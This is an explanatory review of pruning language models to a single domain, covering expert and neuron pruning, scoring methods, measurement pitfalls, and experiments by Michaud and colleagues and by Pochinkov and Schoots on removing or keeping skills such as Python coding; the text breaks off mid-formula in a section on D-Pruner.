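# Pruning language models to one domain: how much other ability is removed, and whether it returns

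## What domain pruning is and how its effect is measured

Pruning means permanently deleting parts of a trained neural network. Engineers mostly use it to make a model smaller while keeping all or nearly all of its abilities. Domain pruning instead targets one subject, such as coding or biology, and aims either to keep that subject and not much else, or to remove it and keep the rest. The usual reason is to run the model on cheaper hardware. Some researchers also hope for a safety benefit, because a model that lacks abilities outside its job would be easier to vouch for than one that has them and usually refuses requests that call for them. Whether pruning can produce such a model depends on how much off-domain ability (everything outside the chosen subject) it removes, and on whether further training brings that ability back.

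### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises that list through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The model's weights are the multipliers used in these calculations. Training sets their values, and a large model has billions of them. A neuron is a small unit inside a layer that multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, so that it responds strongly to some inputs and hardly at all to others. An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, for instance from a name to a later pronoun. In the standard design, the transformer, each layer has a set of attention heads followed by a block of neurons called the feed-forward block.

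Each layer adds a correction to its input. If x_l is the list of numbers entering layer l, the layer computes the correction f_l(x_l) and passes on x_(l+1) = x_l + f_l(x_l). *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) explains that deleting the layer removes the correction, so that x_(l+1) = x_l. The numbers still have the right shape for the next layer, so the model still runs, but less well.

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the feed-forward block with many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The models compressed in *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) include Mixtral-8x7B, which has 8 experts per layer and uses 2; Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 and uses 8; and Kimi-K2, which has 384 and uses 8, plus one that is always on. Kimi-K2 uses about 32 billion of its trillion weights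 for each token.

For a token x, the layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the top k experts,

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its gate value, the weight that the router gives it. The router scores every expert, turns the scores into probabilities and keeps the k largest. Many models then rescale these so that they add up to 1. Some designs also include shared experts, which skip the router; Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, simply add their outputs to the sum.

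To see what a deletion does, suppose each expert outputs a single number instead of a list, and the router selects two of four experts.

| Expert | Router probability | Output | Gate value, all experts present | Gate value, expert 2 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 10 | 0.4 | (gone) |
| 3 | 0.12 | −5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With all four experts in place, the layer outputs 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. When expert 2 is removed, the router selects expert 3, the next-ranked expert, and the output becomes 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3. Part of the damage comes from losing expert 2, and part from using an expert that the router would not otherwise have selected. Lasby and colleagues call the two together the substitution error. Deleting expert 4 would not change the output for this token, but another token may depend on that expert, so judging its importance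 requires a sample of the text that the model will process.

### Choosing what to delete

Unstructured pruning, the finest-grained kind, deletes individual weights. It can remove a large fraction of a model with little loss of accuracy, but the gaps are scattered, so ordinary graphics processors gain little speed without specialised software, according to *POP* (2026). Structured pruning deletes whole units. It can remove neurons or attention heads to make layers narrower, or remove entire layers to make the stack shorter. In an MoE model it can also remove experts, which *MoNE* (2025) treats as a separate branch of structured pruning. The size of the unit also affects how precisely pruning can narrow a model to one domain. Single weights can be targeted precisely, but an expert may hold thousands of neurons, some useful to the domain and some not, that must be kept or removed together.

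The method is much the same at every level. Fully retraining a large model takes too much compute, so, as *From Local to Global* (2025) describes, recent methods prune after training and score the model's parts using a small sample of text called a calibration set. Lasby and colleagues used 1,024 samples of 2,048 tokens for their smaller models, or about two million tokens, whereas Wang and colleagues trained their models on a trillion tokens.

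The most direct way to score a part is to switch it off and measure how much the model's prediction error on the calibration set changes. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, used this score where the computation was practical. Elsewhere they used an estimate that takes less compute, based on the model's gradients (the slope of the error with respect to each weight). Experts can be scored with less work because the router already produces a gate value for each one. Lasby and colleagues multiply this value by the size of the expert's output and average over only the tokens that reach the expert. This protects an expert that the router seldom selects but that matters a good deal when selected. Pruning removes the lowest-scoring parts. An optional step called recovery training then trains the pruned model a little more to repair the wanted ability.

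The calibration set therefore defines the domain in practice. Lasby and colleagues used the same models and scoring methods as in their successful runs, but calibrated on C4, a collection of general web text, instead of coding examples. Accuracy at writing code collapsed, and several of the compressed models produced incoherent output and scored 0%.

Pruning can target a domain in two ways. Pruning to keep scores the model's parts on the wanted domain and deletes those it does not use. The EASY-EP method works this way, and its developers used it to cut the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to half or a quarter of its experts. Pruning to remove scores parts on an unwanted domain and deletes those it uses most. Unlearning involves the same choice. It changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, usually by fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and without deleting any parts.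 Unlearning normally starts from a target to forget. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) defines the goal as removing knowledge of the target domain while preserving general capabilities. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) instead specifies only what the model should retain. The argument is that a list of harmful topics is always incomplete, and forgetting the listed ones generalises poorly to the others. However, this approach requires a clear definition of the wanted abilities, which is feasible for a medical or teaching tool but hardly possible for a general assistant. Pruning to keep has the same advantage and the same limitation.

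Neither direction works cleanly unless different abilities sit in different parts of the network, and often they don't. A polysemantic neuron, for example, responds to a range of unrelated inputs. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network has to represent more features than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping patterns across neurons instead of giving each its own. For example, two neurons might encode French as the pattern (1, 0), chemistry as (−0.5, 0.87) and chess as (−0.5, −0.87). Deleting the second neuron makes chemistry and chess indistinguishable, and deleting the first wipes out French, so no deletion removes chemistry alone. Two abilities that rely on the same parts in this way are entangled, and only experiments can show how entangled a given pair is.

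### Why anyone wants a narrow model

The practical reason for domain pruning is to save memory. A coding assistant doesn't need most of what a general model has learned, but its operator must load the whole model, including experts that go unused for nearly every token. Kimi-K2 needs around 500 gigabytes even with its weights compressed to four bits each, and deleting half the experts saves close to half of that. Deleting experts doesn't save much computation, because the router still selects the same number of them per token. Deleting layers or neurons reduces both memory and computation.

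The safety case is older than today's language models. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that advanced AI could be many task-focused services instead of one general agent, and argued that people can know the limits of such services even when they can't know how the services work inside. He wrote that abilities far from a system's task, such as proving theorems in a vision system or steering a vehicle in a translation system, "will be reliably absent", and that people can use these limits to understand and constrain what the system does.

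More recent proposals are similar. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that an AI agent might be safe to operate if its developers keep its intelligence narrow, either by training it on limited data or by distilling it from a generalist (training a small model to imitate a large one). It adds that some risk remains and that narrow systems could still collude. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) says Microsoft AI's superintelligence team would build domain-specific systems because these pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges". Narrow systems are also easier to test. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, observes that their developers define the task in advance, so they can count errors and break the count down by ethnicity, age or gender.

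These proposals require a limit that someone can demonstrate. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, an essay in favour of "Tool AI" over general autonomous systems, proposes that any autonomous system come with a guarantee on its scope of action, meaning a probability and a reason to believe it. *bounded ai might be viable*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, distinguishes systems by whether anyone can justify an upper bound on their capabilities that rules out catastrophe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the corresponding claim in a safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough to use. In the claim's strong form, the system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it. In the weaker form, the system could cause such harm, and safety depends on restrictions around it and on nobody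 stealing the weights.

Drexler's argument rests on two premises: information absent from a system's training and inputs cannot appear in its outputs, and the pressure to use limited resources efficiently removes off-task abilities. Neither premise holds for a model that was trained on most of the internet and had its off-task parts deleted afterwards, so tests are needed to show that an ability is gone. Drexler also did not think that a safe system must be ignorant. He noted that broad world knowledge can improve a bounded task such as translation, which suggests that a severe cut may harm the task the model is meant to perform.

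There are also domains where even perfect pruning would not make a model much safer. A model pruned to virology, for example, would keep the virology knowledge that could be used to cause harm. *bounded ai might be viable* calls a domain high-risk when the capabilities behind its benefits are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage. Its examples include medical research and life-critical software.

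### Measuring what is left

Raw test scores are a poor guide to how much ability a cut removed. Much of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, above all MMLU, which covers general academic knowledge, and WMDP, which covers knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber hazards. Both offer four options per question, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. The retained share corrects for this:

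retained share = (pruned score − chance score) / (full score − chance score)

Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary MoE model as a baseline, and it scored 42.4% on MMLU. They then kept only the quarter of its experts most relevant to each subject area. Although this pruning was meant to preserve performance in that area, the score there fell by about ten points on average, to roughly 32.4%. The plain ratio of the two scores is 76%. The retained share, which first subtracts the 25% expected from guessing from both scores, is (32.4 − 25) / (42.4 − 25), or 43%. When they kept only an eighth of the experts, the score fell by about fifteen points, which gives a plain ratio of 65% and a retained share of 14%.

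Correcting scores for chance matters most for weak models and for tests with few options. *The Structural Scalpel* (2025) reports an average "performance retention rate" of 95.34% for a LLaMA3-70B model at a 20% pruning rate, on a set of multiple-choice tests that includes some with only two options. If this rate is simply the score after pruning divided by the score before, it overstates how much ability remains. For example, a fall from 80% to 76% on a two-option test keeps 95% of the score but 87% of the ability above chance.

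Once a model scores near chance on a test, the test can barely measure any further loss of ability. In *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026), the small MoE model DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored about 44 to 47% on MMLU with three quarters of its experts and 26 to 29% with half, depending on how the method ranked them. Guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, so removing more experts could hardly lower the result. Yet the models with half their experts still solved about 21% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions with written answers, where guessing earns almost nothing. A chance-level result on one test therefore does not mean the model has stopped working.

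Multiple-choice tests can also mislead in the opposite direction, because the model only has to rate the options, not write anything. Lasby and colleagues compared pruning with merging, which replaces several experts with one averaged expert. When they halved the number of experts in Qwen3-30B, one merging method gave the best multiple-choice average of all the methods they tried (0.542, against 0.721 for the full model), but the model's creative-writing score fell from 0.811 to 0.008.

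Any large cut makes a model worse at most tasks, and fragile abilities are lost early whichever domain the pruning targets. A low score outside the target domain therefore shows narrowing only if the model has kept more of its ability within that domain. For example, a model pruned for coding has become narrower if it retains 90% of its coding ability and 20% of its ability in history, but not if it retains 50% of each. Pruning the same amount at random, or for a different domain, is a useful control for this general damage.

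Scores by subject also show where the losses fall. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), which moves hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can then remove, reports this for biology. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU's questions but account for 57 to 75% of the drop in the MMLU score, while the other subjects stay within 1.2 to 2.8 points. This is good evidence that the loss is targeted, but also evidence of entanglement, since removing the hazardous knowledge also reduced ordinary knowledge of biology and medicine.

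A pruned model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested, and this is the hardest possibility to rule out. Pruning may have broken a small part of a mechanism that is otherwise intact, or the model may no longer answer in the expected format. Unlearning researchers have repeatedly met this problem. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) reviews evidence that common safety fine-tuning hides dangerous knowledge without removing it, that the knowledge can return through adversarial prompts or even by accident, and that specialised unlearning methods have also proved easy to reverse. Unlike fine-tuning, pruning permanently deletes weights, but the remaining weights may be enough to rebuild the ability.

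One way to test whether pruning removed an ability is to measure how much training data, or how many training steps, the model needs to regain it to a stated level. This needs a baseline, ideally a similar model that never had the ability. Suppose such a model needs 20,000 examples to reach 60% on a chemistry test. If the pruned model needs only 200, it had kept most of its chemistry, whatever it scored right after pruning. If it needs 15,000, most of the chemistry was gone. Michaud and colleagues use the same reasoning when they retrain a pruned network too briefly for it to learn a skill from scratch, and treat any recovery as a sign that the mechanism survived. Recovery training meant to repair the wanted ability may also repair the unwanted one.

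When a model's weights are public, the claim that pruning made it safe depends almost entirely on how much training it takes to restore the removed ability, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for methods that durably remove dangerous knowledge from openly released models, and for tests confirming that nobody can easily train it back in. A low WMDP score at release satisfies neither request, because it doesn't measure how easily the knowledge can be restored.

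## Pruning a toy network and a small Llama model to a single skill

Michaud and colleagues asked whether pruning a general network can leave it strong at one skill and remove the rest. They studied networks at three scales: small networks trained on an artificial logic task, a classifier of handwritten digits, and Llama-3.2-1B, Meta's language model with about a billion weights. They tested for loss of the unwanted skill only in the logic-task networks.

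### The parity task

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Michaud and colleagues designed a task called compositional multitask sparse parity, in which each input has a few control bits followed by a longer string of task bits. The control bits specify which subtasks to solve. Each subtask has its own positions among the task bits, and the network must output the parity of the bits in those positions. If several control bits are on, it must output the parity of the bits in all the corresponding subtasks' positions combined.

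Suppose there are three subtasks and the task bits are 101 111 100. Subtask 0 uses the first three bits, subtask 1 the middle three and subtask 2 the last three.

| Control bits | Task bits that count | Number of ones | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 2 | 0 |
| 010 | 111 | 3 | 1 |
| 001 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 101 111 | 5 | 1 |
| 111 | 101 111 100 | 6 | 0 |

In the experiments the positions could lie anywhere in the string, and the network had to discover them from examples. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

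The answer in the last row, 0, can also be computed as the parity of the three single-subtask answers, 0, 1 and 1. A network that can already do the single subtasks therefore has little left to learn, whereas a network trained only on the combined task has to find all nine positions at once.

Networks learned the combined task far more often when they also trained on its subtasks. Michaud and colleagues used four subtasks of four bits each, so the combined task required the parity of 16 bits out of 64. They trained 40 networks on a mixture of the single subtasks and the combined task, and 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples, typically within 200 million. They trained another 40 on the combined task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples, even though these networks saw five times as many examples of it.

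Training on narrow data, Drexler's route to a narrow system, doesn't work in practice for a skill like this. A developer would have to train the network broadly first and then narrow it. The authors call their task fairly contrived, though, and note that many real skills don't need a broad education. A self-driving car, they point out, doesn't have to be trained on a large body of text. How often real skills resemble the parity task is unknown.

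### Scoring the parts, and making them easier to separate

Michaud and colleagues scored parts by switching them off, and they call the result the ablation score. For a part g, which might be one neuron with all its incoming and outgoing weights, it is

s_g = | average over the wanted data of [L(whole network) − L(network without g)] |

where L is the loss, the size of the network's prediction error. The lowest-scoring parts went first.

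Because the formula takes an absolute value, a neuron whose removal would improve the network gets a high score and is kept. The formula also averages over the examples before taking the absolute value, so a neuron that helps on half the examples and hurts equally on the other half scores zero and is among the first removed.

For the language model the authors used the cheaper gradient-based estimate, which they call the attribution score:

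ŝ_g = | Σ (∂L/∂θᵢ) × (−θᵢ) |, summed over the weights θᵢ in g.

The first factor is the slope of the error with respect to a weight, and the second is the change that brings the weight to zero. If a weight is 0.5 and the slope is 0.2, deleting the weight should change the error by about 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.1. A single calculation gives the slopes for every part of the model. The estimate is good only if the slope stays roughly the same as the weight moves to zero.

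The third tool changes the network before anything is deleted. The authors trained it further on the wanted task while adding a penalty called the group lasso:

R = Σ over groups g of √(Σ θᵢ²), summing inside the root over the weights in g.

Training then minimises the error plus λR, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, if two neurons have weights (3, 4) and (0, 0), the penalty is 5 + 0 = 5. If their weights are instead (3, 0) and (4, 0), the penalty is 3 + 4 = 7. So the penalty favours packing the computation into few neurons and leaving the others with zero weights. If a neuron contributes nothing to the wanted task, its weights shrink towards zero, because shrinking them lowers the penalty without increasing the error.

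### Keeping one skill tree and deleting the other

For the pruning test, the authors trained networks with two hidden layers on six subtasks of three bits each. The subtasks formed two skill trees. One contained subtasks 0, 1 and 2 and the combination of all three, and the other contained subtasks 3, 4 and 5 and their combination. The authors aimed to keep the 0-1-2 combination and remove the 3-4-5 combination.

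Michaud and colleagues found neurons with high ablation scores for subtasks in both trees, even though the trees use different input bits and a network could handle them with separate sets of neurons. Ordinary training does not encourage that separation.

Deleting neurons in order of score quickly reduced accuracy on the wanted combination. Another 1,000 training steps on that combination restored the accuracy, even in networks that had lost a fair number of neurons. A network can't learn the combination from scratch in so few steps, so the pruned networks had kept part of the mechanism for it.

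The researchers pruned each network as far as they could while still being able to restore 98% accuracy on the wanted combination. A little extra training could then often partly restore the unwanted skill, the 3-4-5 combination. In those cases, pruning had lowered the score on that combination without fully removing the skill.

Whether this happened depended on luck. The experiment was repeated with five network widths and five random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights). In some networks, pruning hard for one tree removed the other, and short retraining could not restore it. In others, the two stayed entangled. If large models behave the same way, a successful cut on one model is weak evidence about the next, even when both have the same design and training data, so each pruned model would have to be tested separately.

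Group lasso training worked much better. The authors trained a network for 10,000 more steps on the 0-1-2 combination with the penalty on, scored its neurons again, and then pruned it. They could then delete more neurons without harming the wanted skill, and they could not recover the 3-4-5 combination at any level of pruning.

That result suggests that most of the loss came from the penalised training. If the skill was already beyond recovery in networks that had lost few neurons, the later deletions mainly made the network smaller. It is less clear how much the penalty itself contributed, because 10,000 steps of training on one task alone may also cause forgetting. Training a second network for just as long without the penalty would separate the two effects. The recovery attempts were also short, so they show that the skill did not return quickly, but not that relearning it would take as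 much training as learning it the first time.

### Even digits: pruning against distillation

Michaud and colleagues next asked whether pruning is a good way to build a small specialist model, compared with the alternatives. They used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and chose recognising the even digits as the skill to keep. Their general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and was 98.7% accurate.

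They compared four ways of getting a smaller network from there:

- training a new one from scratch on even digits;
- distilling one from the general network on even digits;
- pruning the general network gradually during group lasso training;
- pruning it at once by attribution score and then retraining it.

Every network had to reach 97% accuracy, and the authors recorded how many neurons it had and how many training examples it needed. For a given network size, both kinds of pruning needed fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch, and the gap was widest for the larger networks. Aggressive pruning could also reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, which the other two methods could not. The group lasso was very sensitive to its settings, and it often helped to prune quickly, despite the damage to the network, and then train without the penalty.

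Pruning is clearly more efficient, at least on a small and easy problem, but the result is ambiguous for safety. Pruning needs fewer examples because the pruned network inherits working parts from the general one. Those parts may include some that recognise odd digits, which a network trained from scratch on even digits has never seen. The authors did not test any of these networks on odd digits, so the experiment cannot show whether pruning also left the most ability to recognise them.

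### Python code in Llama-3.2-1B

For Llama-3.2-1B, the task to preserve was predicting the next token in Python files from a public collection of code. Michaud and colleagues first deleted neurons from the model's feed-forward blocks by attribution score alone, and the prediction error rose steeply after even modest cuts. Training with a group lasso penalty made the rise gentler but slightly worsened the model's starting performance. A small amount of ordinary retraining on Python also repaired the damage, even in models trained without the penalty. Because retraining without the penalty was more efficient, the researchers used it for the main comparison instead of group lasso, which had cleanly removed a skill from the toy network.

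In the main comparison they deleted both neurons and residual dimensions. A residual dimension is one position in the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, and deleting it removes every weight that reads from it or writes to it. They tried six combinations. Each feed-forward weight links one neuron to one residual dimension and survives only if both do, which gives the last column.

| Neurons deleted | Residual dimensions deleted | Feed-forward weights left |
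|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 50% | 5% |
| 95% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 90% | 1% |

After these very deep cuts, the authors retrained the models on Python and compared them with nine networks of various sizes trained from scratch, and with others distilled from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. For the same size and amount of Python data, the pruned models predicted code substantially better than either group. The authors present this result as tentative because they did not adjust the training settings for each model size, and all three methods could probably do better. The comparison also assumes that someone has already paid to train the general model.

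As a control, they deleted parts at random and retrained in the same way. Targeted pruning was better at first, but the difference vanished after moderate retraining. In one run they removed half the neurons and a fifth of the residual dimensions by attribution score. After 5,365 steps, the model had returned to the original's error of about 1.3 nats per token, equivalent to giving the correct next token a probability of about 27%. The randomly pruned model was at 1.301 nats at the same step. If these runs used the same batches as the other language-model training, 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the retraining took about 350 million tokens.

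Keeping the parts that mattered most for Python gave the model an early advantage that did not last. The paper connects this with its toy-network result. If Llama had separate sets of neurons for Python and for other abilities, random deletion should have done lasting harm to its Python, or at least more harm than deleting only the non-Python neurons. The paper concludes that the ability is spread widely, but notes that attribution scores may have missed a real division.

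The authors checked the attribution scores against true ablation scores on a batch of Python files. The two agreed fairly well for neurons, with a correlation of 0.80 between their logarithms, but the correlation was only 0.05 for residual dimensions, so choosing dimensions by score was already close to choosing them at random. Deleting a whole dimension affects every layer at once, which is probably too large a change for a linear estimate. *PALS* (2026) reports a related failure, in which using gradient-based scores to set the share of weights deleted from each layer did worse than setting the shares at random. A cleaner version of the control would delete only neurons, where the scores are informative.

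Other work makes it unlikely that the result is just an artefact of bad scores. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Randomness in LLM Pruning* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that random structured pruning is a strong baseline, mainly when the cuts are small. In *DRPruning* (2024), a pruning method made quite different choices of neurons, but the resulting models did not differ significantly in how well they predicted text. The paper's explanation is that many parameters are interchangeable. Such a model can lose any of several sets of neurons and rebuild the same ability from what is left, which helps with compression but makes it harder to remove an ability permanently.

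The choice of parts does seem to matter when retraining is short. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) pruned Llama models of 3 and 8 billion weights with the same kind of gradient score. They calibrated on school mathematics problems, general text from books, or both, and retrained with only 1.5 million tokens from each dataset used. Scoring the parts on mathematics, alone or mixed with general text, gave the best results. This retraining was a few hundred times shorter than the run in which random pruning caught up, so the two findings are compatible. It is a reasonable guess that choosing parts well reduces the retraining needed and that enough retraining makes up for a bad choice, but the study tested only one wanted domain and one family of models.

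### What the Llama experiment did not measure

The main gap in the work is that Michaud and colleagues did not evaluate the digit classifiers or the Llama models outside the wanted domain. They write that doing so would have made the paper more complete. Their results don't show whether a Llama model left with 1% of its feed-forward weights and retrained on Python could still answer a question about Roman history.

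The random-pruning result doesn't rule out narrowing a model by pruning, even if it means that pruning can't find the Python neurons. Two models can be equally good at Python and differ greatly in everything else, so the targeted model may have lost more knowledge of history than the randomly pruned one, or less. Such heavy deletion followed by training only on code must also have done a lot of damage to other abilities, but it is unknown whether targeting adds to that damage, or how much training would bring the lost abilities back. Giving both models a test such as MMLU before and after retraining would have answered the first question.

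Prediction error on Python files is also a limited measure of the ability that pruning was meant to preserve. Salim and colleagues found that abilities fail at very different points as a model shrinks. In their 8-billion-weight model, removing 30% of the prunable structure lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 0.74 to 0.41, and the model largely lost the ability to produce correctly structured output. Scores on knowledge and reasoning tests fell more slowly and were still above half their original level with 50% removed, although guessing accounts for a good part of the remaining score. Plain text prediction lasted longest. A pruned model can therefore match the original's prediction error on code and still be a poor coding assistant.

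Salim and colleagues attribute much of the lost performance to models no longer answering in the expected form, or at all, rather than to lost knowledge. If they are right, this is a worry for narrowing, because retraining could restore a pruned model's chemistry score without teaching it any chemistry. There is a hint of this in their data. General abilities and instruction-following improved after retraining on every dataset they tried, including mathematics alone, although the average gains were one percentage point or less.

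The pruning method was also about as simple as it could be, and Michaud and colleagues say they cannot rule out that a more sophisticated one would separate skills better. One weakness is that they scored all the parts once and then deleted many of them. Salim and colleagues found that such scores go out of date as pruning proceeds. After they removed 10% of the structure, the importance ranking of the surviving parts still correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with the original ranking, but after they removed 50%, the correlation fell to between 0.69 and 0.77. Deleting a little at a time and rescoring would probably have been a better way to choose what to remove, particularly for cuts of 80% or 90%.

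### Many circuits or one algorithm

Michaud and colleagues end by asking what makes a language model good at many things. It may have learned a large collection of separate circuits, each specific to a task. If so, it should be possible in principle to move the circuits for one task into a small model and leave out the rest. Alternatively, the model may apply a single general algorithm to everything, in which case a narrow system as strong as a general one could be hard to make.

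If the first picture is right, the skills are separable, and the failures above came from technique: neurons are the wrong units to separate skills by, as the superposition hypothesis would also predict. Better units, or training that moves each skill into its own neurons, would then fix the problem. The group lasso result on the toy network is encouraging but not decisive, because the authors built the parity task out of separate skills.

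If the second picture is right, no choice of which units to prune will do much to remove the abilities people worry about most. Pruning could still delete stored facts, such as the properties of a particular toxin. But whatever lets the model reason about Python would also let it reason about chemistry, and a user could supply the missing facts in a prompt or through a little retraining. Pruning enough to prevent this would also ruin the model's Python. The truth may well lie between the two pictures, with a shared core of language and reasoning and much separable knowledge around it. How far a model can be narrowed would then depend on whether the dangerous abilities come from that knowledge or from the core.

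The random-pruning result is consistent with both many overlapping circuits and one widely spread algorithm, since neither would leave a distinct set of Python neurons. Dividing a network in a different way gives some evidence for separable parts. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, published in May 2026 by a company that studies the inner workings of models, notes that neurons and attention heads often don't match any clear function. Its researchers instead split the weight matrices of a 67-million-weight language model into about 10,000 simple pieces that add up to the original weights. They trained the split so that each prediction would need as few pieces as possible. This let them identify the small set of pieces that makes the model continue "the princess lost" with "her" and not "his". They also found a piece that recognises the eyes of emoticons. Editing it made the model complete every emoticon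 with a shocked face, with side effects about as small as those of fine-tuning.

Pieces of this kind can stretch across many neurons, so removing one means adjusting weights throughout a matrix. This saves little memory because the matrix stays the same size, but it might help a lot if an operator wants to remove an ability. So far the method has isolated pronouns and emoticons in a model far smaller than Llama-3.2-1B, and it is not yet known whether it would work as well on something as broad as chemistry.

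## Deleting the neurons and weights a skill uses in dense models

Michaud and colleagues tested their pruned Llama models only on Python. A year earlier, in *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) had measured how pruning affected both the targeted skill and other abilities, in dense models of up to 6.9 billion weights. They mainly did the reverse of Michaud and colleagues, deleting the neurons that coding uses and trying to keep the other abilities.

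### Removing coding ability

Their method, selective pruning, gives each neuron n a score that compares its activity on two samples of text:

score(n) = I(unwanted text, n) / (I(wanted text, n) + ε)

I is the neuron's importance, and ε is a small constant that avoids division by zero. Most neurons output values near zero most of the time, so Pochinkov and Schoots measured importance by how far a neuron's output is from zero. They tried four versions of this measure and mostly used the average absolute output. They deleted the highest-scoring neurons first.

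Three invented neurons show how the ranking works (ignoring ε):

| Neuron | Average output on code | Average output on general text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 |
| B | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.25 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.002 | 10 |

The method removes neuron C first, although it does almost nothing, and then A. Neuron B is the most active of the three on code, but it is removed last because it is nearly as active on general text. The method therefore removes only the part of coding ability that depends on neurons used for little else, and leaves the part that shares neurons with ordinary language. It also takes little compute, because the ratio needs only a record of outputs, whereas a true ablation score requires a separate test of each neuron. Every experiment ran on a single graphics card.

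The wanted text came from the Pile, a large general collection, excluding material labelled as coming from the code-hosting site GitHub. The unwanted text was GitHub code in many programming languages. Pochinkov and Schoots pruned four families of language models: OPT and Galactica from Meta, Pythia from EleutherAI, and RoBERTa, which fills in missing words. They deleted 2% of the feed-forward neurons at a time and recalculated the scores after each step, partly because earlier research had found that when one part of a model is removed, another may perform its function.

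In the largest OPT model tested, with 6.7 billion weights, pruning reduced accuracy at predicting the next token by about 80% on code and 20% on general text. Lighter pruning reduced it by about 35% on code and 5% on general text. The damage was clearly targeted, but a 20% loss on general text is large. Perplexity, which rises as the model assigns less probability to the correct token, shows the same pattern. When it had risen 64-fold on code, it had doubled on general text, which means that the typical probability of the correct token there had halved.

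Some of the remaining accuracy on code probably reflects very little skill, because code is full of spaces, line breaks and brackets that are easy to predict. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore repeated the measurement without the 50 most common tokens, and the pruning looked slightly more selective.

They also ran the reverse task, keeping code and deleting what general text uses, which in effect builds a coding specialist. Their curves show that general text again lost more accuracy than code did. But the methods for choosing neurons were less reliable. Average absolute output was no longer the best of the four measures for feed-forward neurons, and some ways of pruning attention did worse than random deletion. This is probably because code files are full of English comments and names, so a coding model needs a lot of ordinary language, while a model for general text needs little code.

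Some pairs of abilities are easier to separate than others. In image classifiers, recognising birds was easy to separate from recognising everything else. In language models, Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text.

The gap between the fall in code accuracy and the fall in general accuracy also depends on the model and on which parts the pruning targets. The next table gives the largest gap, in percentage points, that Pochinkov and Schoots found at any stage of the pruning.

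| Neurons deleted | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

Deleting whole attention heads was much less selective than deleting single neurons of either kind. Pythia is the only one of the four models trained without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to spread each skill over more neurons and make it harder to remove. The results suggest the opposite, although the models differ in many other ways and nobody has run a controlled comparison here.

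In a smaller test on Llama-2-7B, Pochinkov and Schoots deleted the 0.5% of feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of attention neurons that were most active on toxic comments. The share of toxic outputs fell from 1.5% to zero, while MMLU fell from 33.6% to 33.0%, a retained share of 93%. After a second step of the same size, MMLU could fall to 0%, far below guessing, with perplexity above 100,000. They suspect that the second step deleted a few neurons with very large outputs on which the whole model depends. Scoring neurons by a ratio does not protect these, because a neuron with outputs of 100 and 50 gets the same score as one with outputs of 0.1 and 0.05.

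Pochinkov and Schoots think pruning is more likely than other methods to remove a behaviour rather than hide it. They did not test this by retraining the models, which they considered too costly. They also leave open whether the pruned models lost knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text laid out like code.

### Keeping medicine or law

In *Pruning as a Domain-specific LLM Extractor*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) pruned individual weights instead of neurons. Their method, D-Pruner, removes half the weights in each layer of Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights, and aims to preserve the ability to handle many kinds of task within medicine or within law. They argue that earlier methods lost either specialist knowledge, by pruning with general web text, or fluency and flexibility, by pruning with data from a single task.

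D-Pruner first estimates each weight's general importance G, the rise in error on general web text if the weight became zero. It then measures the slope g of the prediction error on 1,000 medical or legal examples, and adds a penalty for changing weights that have a high G. The model's weights never actually change at this stage. D-Pruner only calculates what one small training step would do, and uses the result for scoring. Put together, the formulas in the paper give a combined slope of

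g × (1 + 2λα²GF),

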